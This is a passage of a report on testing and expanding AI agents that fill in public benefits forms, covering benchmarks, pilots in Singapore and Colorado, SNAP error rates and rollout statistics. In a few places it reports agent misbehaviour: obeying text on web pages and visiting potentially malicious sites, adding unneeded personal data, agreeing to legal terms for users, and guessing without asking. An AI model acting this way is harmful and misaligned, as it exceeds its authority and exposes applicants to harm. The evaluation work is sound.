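*HealthAdminBench* (2026) is the recent test closest to benefits work. It has 135 healthcare administration tasks on simulated portals, including requests for an insurer's approval for treatment. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is broader and harder. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an expense claim, the agent has to find the right receipts, notice a new email and ask the user about an inconsistency.

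The table separates credit for parts of a task from the share of tasks the agent finished completely.

| Test | Agent | Partial credit | Fully finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthAdminBench | GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 36.3% or less |
| HealthAdminBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | 36.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, all tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | Not given |
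| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict scoring | Claude Fable 5.1 | Not given | 41.7% |

The scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its model. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% includes partial credit, so it is not the share of tasks the model finished. An agent can earn most of the credit for a task and still miss a step that ruins the result. The scores also cover only the offline tasks in a later version of the test, so the rise from 54.8% is not a clean measure of progress.

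The 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 is from AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), a leaderboard that compiles published scores. It may not be comparable with the 20.6% because, according to OpenAI, Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for its own Fable 5.1 results. Still, agents probably finish far more of these tasks now than in June, and models released since September may do even better.

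A 40-field form is also much shorter than most OSWorld 2.0 tasks, so these scores probably understate how often a current agent could fill one in correctly. The kinds of failure are more informative than the percentages. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents handled individual clicks well but guessed instead of asking the user, missed information that arrived partway through a task, and skipped checks. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better at asking the user when the answer could change the outcome, but a benefits office should test that on its own forms.

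### What simulated portals leave out

These tests mostly use copies of websites. *FormFactory* (2025), which simulates 20 forms, says that testing on real platforms is often impractical. *OSWorld 2.0* hosts its own versions of 31 web services, partly to avoid page layouts that change and defenses that block automated visitors. Using copies makes the tests repeatable, but real benefits portals have both changing layouts and these defenses. The tests also never require an agent to wait for a client to find a document, such as a pay stub.

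The high scores of some simpler systems call for even more caution. Keerthana and Gupta's full system filled in all its forms correctly, including those with planted errors such as reversed dates. But fixed rules rather than a language model decided what went into each box, and the researchers had stored the right corrections in the records. Keerthana and Gupta say the result doesn't show that the system is ready for live portals.

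With some of those stored corrections removed, the system stopped on 31.4% of forms and left them for staff. It caught every unsafe case, so stopping was correct. A benefits office that counted only finished drafts would record a 68.6% success rate and might prefer an agent that guessed. The office should count justified stops separately from correct drafts and failures.

Riverside's pilot involved real portals and families. Route Fifty reported that the pilot was meant to increase form accuracy and submissions, but no workflow success rate from it appears to be public.

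### Singapore's tests with Google

The Singapore government has tested agents on a task much like Riverside's, helping people apply for social assistance. From August 2025, three of its agencies and Google spent about four months trying out agents that operate a browser, according to *AI Agents* (2026), a summary by the country's Cyber Security Agency (CSA). They also used the agents to check government websites for faults and test the safety of chatbots.

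The agent could guide an applicant or social worker through the whole application. According to Fintech News Singapore, it noticed missing or inconsistent information, such as incomplete financial details, and asked for clarification. This is encouraging because agents in other tests often fail by guessing. But the agency's summary gives no success rate for applications.

How testers define success affects which of the agent's mistakes they catch. If they had graded only the required fields, they would have missed the unnecessary personal details that the agent often included, occasionally after asking for confirmation. The agent also occasionally mistook text on a page for instructions and went to other, potentially malicious websites. It could have done so and still returned to complete the form perfectly.

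The agents worked from screenshots, which caused trouble with dense text. IMDA reports that the agent in the chatbot tests had difficulty copying long responses accurately. A benefits agent could have the same problem with a long explanation of a family's circumstances, so an office should include some long explanations in its practice cases.

### The SNAP payment error rate

SNAP already has a national measure of accuracy, the payment error rate, and states have a growing financial reason to care about it. It measures how accurately states decide who is eligible and how much they should receive. The rate comes from quality control reviews of sampled cases and adds overpayments and underpayments together. If a state paid one household $100 too much and another $100 too little, the errors would total $200, even though the state spent the right amount overall.

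The rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in incorrect payments, according to USDA (2026), slightly below the 10.93% that USDA (2025) reported for the year before. The department said in the earlier release that the rate does not measure fraud. Feeding America (2026), a network of food banks, attributes the errors to unintentional mistakes by state agencies with outdated technology and too few staff.

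Under a 2025 federal law, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their SNAP benefit costs, with the share rising with the error rate. In most cases this will start as early as October 1, 2027, and the 2025 rates are the first that could determine a state's share. All but 10 states were above 6%, according to Grocery Dive. A state that issues $1 billion in benefits a year would owe nothing at 5.9% but at least $50 million at 6%.

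A vendor could easily use this threat to sell a form-filling agent. Route Fifty presented Riverside's tool partly as a response to the new costs. More accurate applications could plausibly reduce payment errors, but the state's rate can't be used to tell whether a particular agent is reducing them.

A state's overall SNAP payment error rate may barely change if an agent handles only a small share of cases. For example, if an agent drafts applications for households that receive 0.2% of the state's SNAP benefits and cuts their payment error rate from 10% to 5%, the state's overall rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. A quality control sample of 2,400 cases would include about five that used the agent.

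The rate also mixes the agent's errors with other people's. An eligibility worker can miscalculate a benefit from a correct form, or fix an incorrect one before any money is paid. A household's income may also change after it applies. APHSA, which represents state human services agencies, warns that the rates are complex and can fluctuate significantly (APHSA, 2026). The rates are also slow to appear. USDA published the 2025 figure in June 2026, almost nine months after the fiscal year ended.

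The most serious omission from the SNAP payment error rate is families who get nothing. Ballotpedia's *USDA releases SNAP error rate data* defines payment errors as benefits that a state issues incorrectly, so the rate excludes wrongful denials and abandoned applications. For example, a homeless family that gave up because it couldn't prove its address would get no benefits, but this wouldn't count as an error.

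## When the evidence is enough to expand

An office can expand its use of an agent by giving it to more caseworkers, using it for more forms or programs, or removing checkpoints. Each of these needs different evidence, so a good success rate in a pilot isn't enough to decide whether to expand.

### More users, more forms or fewer checkpoints

When an office adds caseworkers, the main uncertainty is how well the new people will review the agent's drafts. IMDA suggests starting with trained or experienced users. That makes a pilot safer, but its results may overstate how well newcomers will catch the agent's mistakes. Before a large expansion, an office could give some of the new caseworkers the planted-error test and compare their scores with the pilot group's.

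When an office adds a form, the main question is whether the agent can draft it correctly. A perfect record on SNAP forms is weak evidence that the agent can handle Medicaid forms, because SNAP mostly counts people who buy and cook food together as a household, while Medicaid mostly goes by who files taxes together. The office should test the agent on old Medicaid applications with known answers, then run a small pilot with every checkpoint in place.

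Before removing a checkpoint, the office has to know which errors caseworkers catch there. Suppose the agent leaves a household member out of 40 of 1,000 drafts, and caseworkers correct 36 of them at the checkpoint that asks who lives in the home. Only 4 of the submitted applications are then missing someone. If the final review would have caught only 10 of those 36 errors, removing the checkpoint would raise the number of wrong applications from 4 to 30. The office could measure the effect by switching the checkpoint off in a random half of sessions and having a second person ask the client about the household before the client signs.

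It also helps to make one change at a time. If an office adds caseworkers and a new form in the same month and errors rise, it won't know which change to undo.

### The Colorado trial

Magesh and colleagues ran one of the few randomized trials of AI inside a benefits agency, with Colorado's unemployment insurance agency and the US Department of Labor taking part. They built a tool that helped adjudicators, the eligibility workers who decide unemployment claims, write follow-up questions to workers and employers. For example, if a worker quit over safety concerns, the adjudicator might need to ask what the danger was.

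One AI model suggested topics and another drafted questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. Both were small open models that ran on the agency's own systems, because the agency did not let claimants' data leave those systems.

Eight adjudicators worked on 200 real past claims in which the employee had quit. They alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and each claim went to two adjudicators with the tool and two without. The study produced 788 drafts instead of the planned 800 because one adjudicator was promoted partway through.

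All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only half thought it saved time. Drafting took an average of 4 seconds less with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool sped up some cases that were already quick, but on complicated ones adjudicators spent the time they saved on editing. They asked an average of 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it.

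To judge quality, six reviewers from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management made 1,598 comparisons between drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included the questions the agency had originally sent, or the tool's unedited drafts.

| Drafts compared | Comparisons | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicators with the tool and without it | 750 | No clear preference (p = 0.37) |
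| The tool alone and the original questions | 90 | Tool 54%, original 31%, tie 14% (p = 0.1) |
| Adjudicators without the tool and the original questions | 105 | Adjudicators 56%, original 26% (p = 0.001) |
| Adjudicators with the tool and the tool alone | 202 | Adjudicators with the tool (p < 0.001) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a preference at least this strong if the reviewers had no real preference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, so the paper's claim that the tool "significantly outperformed" the original questions is too strong.

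Adjudicators in the trial who worked without AI also improved on the original questions, by a wider margin than the tool did. If the agency had compared its pilot only with past work, it would have seen better drafts and probably credited the tool for the improvement.

Magesh and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The eight adjudicators, whom the agency did not choose at random, may have been unusually skilled. It may also have helped that they had no backlog and that the trial software put all the relevant information in one place. Or they may have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect).

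The trial can't distinguish between these. The researchers think the tool would probably help inexperienced staff during a surge in claims, which is plausible but needs a separate test.

The tool may also have made adjudicators' work more consistent. Two adjudicators said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred their colleagues' drafts to theirs when the two worked without the tool, but this gap disappeared when they used it. That would matter to claimants, whose benefits shouldn't depend on who handles their case. But this result rests on two people, whom the researchers grouped by their answers to a survey after the trial.

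The adjudicators seemed to review the tool's work properly. They sent its draft unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarded it. This result is more encouraging than the one from the Los Angeles experiment, perhaps because the adjudicators were experienced and people are more likely to edit a draft question than a multiple-choice answer.

With eight adjudicators, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also measured the quality of questions, not whether claimants got faster or more accurate decisions. Today's models are much stronger than the ones it used, so a new trial might find an improvement, but it would still need an unassisted group working under the same conditions. Riverside's public evidence is mostly staff opinion, and in Colorado, staff liked a tool that had no measurable effect on their average speed or quality.

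### How many applications it takes to rule out rare harm

A pilot can be large enough to measure common mistakes but too small to detect rare ones. Suppose an office carefully checks 300 applications and finds no serious errors. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none:

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

The office can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate of serious errors is below about 1%. If it then used the agent for 50,000 households, about 500 of them could have serious errors on their forms. When reviewers check *n* applications and find no serious errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

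| Applications checked, with no serious errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Households affected out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 4,750 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 50 |

A single serious error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or almost 800 households.

These figures hold only if the applications are independent, which is unlikely if the same few people handled them. A common adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of applications per caseworker and *ρ* measures how similar each caseworker's results are. If 20 caseworkers each handle 15 applications and *ρ* is 0.05, the 300 applications provide only as much information as about 176 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 1.7%.

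Checkers can also miss errors. If they catch only 80% of serious errors, finding none in 300 independent applications puts the upper limit on the serious error rate at about 1.2% instead of 1%.

Most small offices could not call clients to check 3,000 applications, but they could share results with other offices that use the same version of the agent, or test rare situations with practice cases. IMDA recommends testing agents at scale and on varied data to find unlikely but harmful behavior. Running one practice case 3,000 times would not be enough because it would not show how the agent handles families in other situations.

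An office can add a few caseworkers without first proving that harm is almost impossible. With 500 more applications, a 1% error rate would affect about five families, and the office could probably find and help them. A much larger expansion needs stronger evidence because the same error rate would harm many more people.

### Checking each group separately

A good average can hide a group that the agent fails, such as homeless clients who have a mailing address. An office should therefore report results separately for each language, household type and form, but this leaves fewer applications in each group.

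Suppose the 300 error-free applications include 240 from English speakers, 45 from Spanish speakers and 15 from Vietnamese speakers. The upper limits on the error rates for these groups are about 1.2%, 6.4% and 18%. The office has reasonable evidence that the error rate is low for English speakers, but almost none for Vietnamese speakers.

An office can check a larger share of applications from small groups. It should choose the groups in advance, based on where the agent is likely to struggle. If the agent performs equally well for 20 groups, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will wrongly look different.

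USDA has proposed something similar for states. Under a January notice, states would report data on major SNAP changes every quarter, from the quarter before a pilot until a year after full rollout, with separate figures for households with an older or disabled member (PolicyRisk, 2026). The data from before the pilot would provide a baseline, but as Colorado's trial showed, results can improve during a pilot for reasons other than the AI.

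### The seven federal practices

US federal rules also set conditions for moving beyond a pilot. For high-impact AI, OMB, the White House budget office that issued M-25-21, requires agencies to follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects real-world outcomes.
2. Complete an impact assessment that compares the expected benefits with the existing process. Someone who did not help develop the AI must review it, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.
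3. Monitor the AI for harm and unexpected changes.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback.

None of the seven practices includes a maximum error rate or a minimum sample size, so an agency could complete them all and still have weak evidence.

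Pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and they are limited in scale and duration. Where possible, people must also be able to opt in or out. A federal pilot that keeps growing will therefore eventually lose its exemption, although the memo doesn't define "limited".

The memo doesn't bind a county or charity that buys its own agent, even to fill in forms for a federally funded program, but it could cover an agent that a contractor runs for a federal agency. The Executive Office of the President presumes AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for an agency's decisions or actions about people's ability to apply for critical federal benefits.

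State SNAP agencies need USDA's approval. Under the 2024 rules, that approval came as a waiver or demonstration project, according to APHSA's *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2024). USDA's framework for state and local agencies (2024) covers human review and notifying the department.

Federal agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put M-25-21's practices in place or stop using AI that did not comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the mixed results after contacting 28 agencies:

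- The Department of Labor said it had met the requirements and had paused or ended anything that fell short.
- Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to development.
- NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its public inventory listed the independent review as incomplete.
- The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them.
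- Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services neither replied nor posted updated inventories.

FedScoop did not report on USDA. Most of these accounts also came from the agencies themselves, and a completed inventory entry doesn't show that a safeguard works.

### Staged rollouts in Singapore and the UK

A staged rollout limits how many people an undiscovered problem can affect. SNAP already does this for the computer systems that determine eligibility. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service has one set of requirements for moving a system from testing to a pilot and another for moving from the pilot to full rollout.

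GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, introduced two AI coding agents in October 2025 and a third in April 2026, according to IMDA. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use them, and only on lower-risk systems. GovTech also barred the agents from connecting to outside tools until it had built central monitoring and a process for approving connections.

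The second phase, starting in May 2026, would add developers at other government agencies first, then contractors. GovTech's own developers would get the approved connections before anyone else, so most new users would not start with the newest features.

GovTech also found that frequent approval requests were a burden. It let developers run some commands without approval inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what an agent can affect. This is a useful precedent for removing checkpoints because the sandbox replaced some of the protection that approvals had provided. A sandbox would work less well for benefits forms because it can't prevent a wrong answer about who lives in a household. IMDA reports these lessons but no error rates, so the case is better evidence for how to organize a rollout than for how safe that rollout was.

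The UK's "Scan, Pilot, Scale" approach follows a similar sequence. The government chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for job seekers on GOV.UK and test it before a wider rollout. Tarre's *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK* (2026) dates the announcement to January 2026. FutureScot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* reported that using the assistant would be optional and that the pilot would probably begin later that year. Anthropic's announcement includes no results and no criteria for expanding beyond the pilot.

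The UK has more experience with GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about government services. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. The team measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and trust. Testing with that many questions can reveal fairly rare mistakes if someone checks enough of the answers. But the new assistant is meant to guide people through government processes, so it needs its own evidence.

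### Intuit's SNAP applications

A wide release can go badly without enough coordination, as Intuit's release of Benefit Assist did. By January 2015, this free feature in Intuit's tax software, TurboTax, was letting users apply for SNAP, and state agencies were asking USDA about applications they had not expected.

Intuit stopped submitting applications on January 30, 2015, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Guidance to State Agencies on processing SNAP Applications Submitted by Intuit (TurboTax)* (2015). NCDHHS's *Turbo Tax Applications* (2015), a letter from North Carolina's health department, describes a February 2 call in which Intuit agreed to stop. The two accounts are compatible if Intuit had already stopped sending forms before the call. By February 6, Intuit had brought the service back by linking users to the state's own portal.

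Several problems contributed to the failure. Some applications arrived without the state's instructions or voter registration form, and states questioned whether the signatures were valid. The federal guidance also covered what to do with applications that contained only symbols. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits? (Part 2)*, a much later account from a benefits technology company, confirms that states received some. Propel blames a lack of coordination with the public sector, while Intuit said it stopped for maintenance and refinement.

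North Carolina also found that TurboTax was apparently showing people the wrong benefit amounts. Some families already on SNAP thought they were reapplying to get the higher or lower amount on the screen, but they did not need to apply again.

USDA had no authority to make Intuit stop. States still had to process every validly filed application, including those already in their offices when the service shut down. Intuit later released the Benefit Assist code for others to use.

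Benefit Assist predates today's AI agents, but these agents could cause similar problems. In Propel's tests on SNAP applications, leading agents found the right websites but entered some wrong information and agreed to legal terms on the user's behalf. Propel recommends marking AI-assisted applications so that agencies can track denials and other problems among them. A state could then use the mark to find every affected family, even if the company had stopped cooperating.

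### A worked expansion decision

Suppose an office has 20 caseworkers using an agent for SNAP forms and wants to add 60 more, with the same form and checkpoints. The numbers in this example are invented.

The office randomly chooses 30 of the 60 to start using the agent. The other 30 keep filling in forms by hand for 12 weeks. Each week, staff randomly select 50 submitted applications from each group and call the clients to confirm their housing, household members and income. If possible, the callers shouldn't know which forms the agent drafted. They pass on any mistakes for correction. At 20 minutes each, the 1,200 calls would take 400 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's full-time work.

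Before starting, the office defines a serious error as a wrong answer that could change the family's eligibility or benefit amount. It will expand only if two conditions hold:

- The 95% confidence interval rules out a serious error rate more than 2 percentage points higher with the agent than by hand.
- The workflow success rate is at least as high with the agent as by hand, so that abandoned applications count too.

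After 12 weeks, 48 of the 600 forms filled in by hand have a serious error (8%), compared with 30 of the 600 drafted by the agent (5%). With the earlier adjustment for similar results from the same caseworker, the interval for the difference runs from about 7 percentage points fewer forms with serious errors with the agent to 1 point more, so the agent meets the first condition.

If both groups had an 8% error rate, the interval for the difference between them would run from about 4 percentage points better to 4 points worse. The office couldn't rule out a harmful increase in errors, so it would have to continue the trial or keep the agent limited to its current users.

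As planned, the office also looks separately at homeless clients. Among them, 10 of 40 agent-drafted forms have a serious error, compared with 3 of 40 forms filled in by hand. These samples are small, but the gap is large enough to justify filling in homeless clients' forms by hand until the office has checked more of them. It can still expand the agent's use for other clients.

The office needs a rule for when to pause the agent before the 12 weeks are over. The office will pause it immediately if the agent submits a form without permission or puts one client's information on another's form. The office will also pause it if 9 or more of the week's 50 agent-drafted forms have a serious error.

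If the agent's true error rate were 8%, the same as for drafting by hand, the weekly limit would cause an unnecessary pause in about 18% of such trials. If the true rate were 20%, the limit would catch the problem in the first week about 69% of the time and within two weeks about 91% of the time. A stricter limit would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. A few good weeks could easily be luck, so the office shouldn't expand early because of them.

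To roll back, the office switches off the agent the same day and caseworkers return to filling in forms by hand. This works only if caseworkers still have the time and skill to do so, which the office should test before the trial. Staff then have to find every application drafted with the faulty version, call the families who may be affected, and send corrections to the state agency before it decides those cases.

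Once the developer has fixed the agent, the office tests it on practice cases and restarts the 12 weeks. The earlier results came from a different version, so they can't count toward the new decision.
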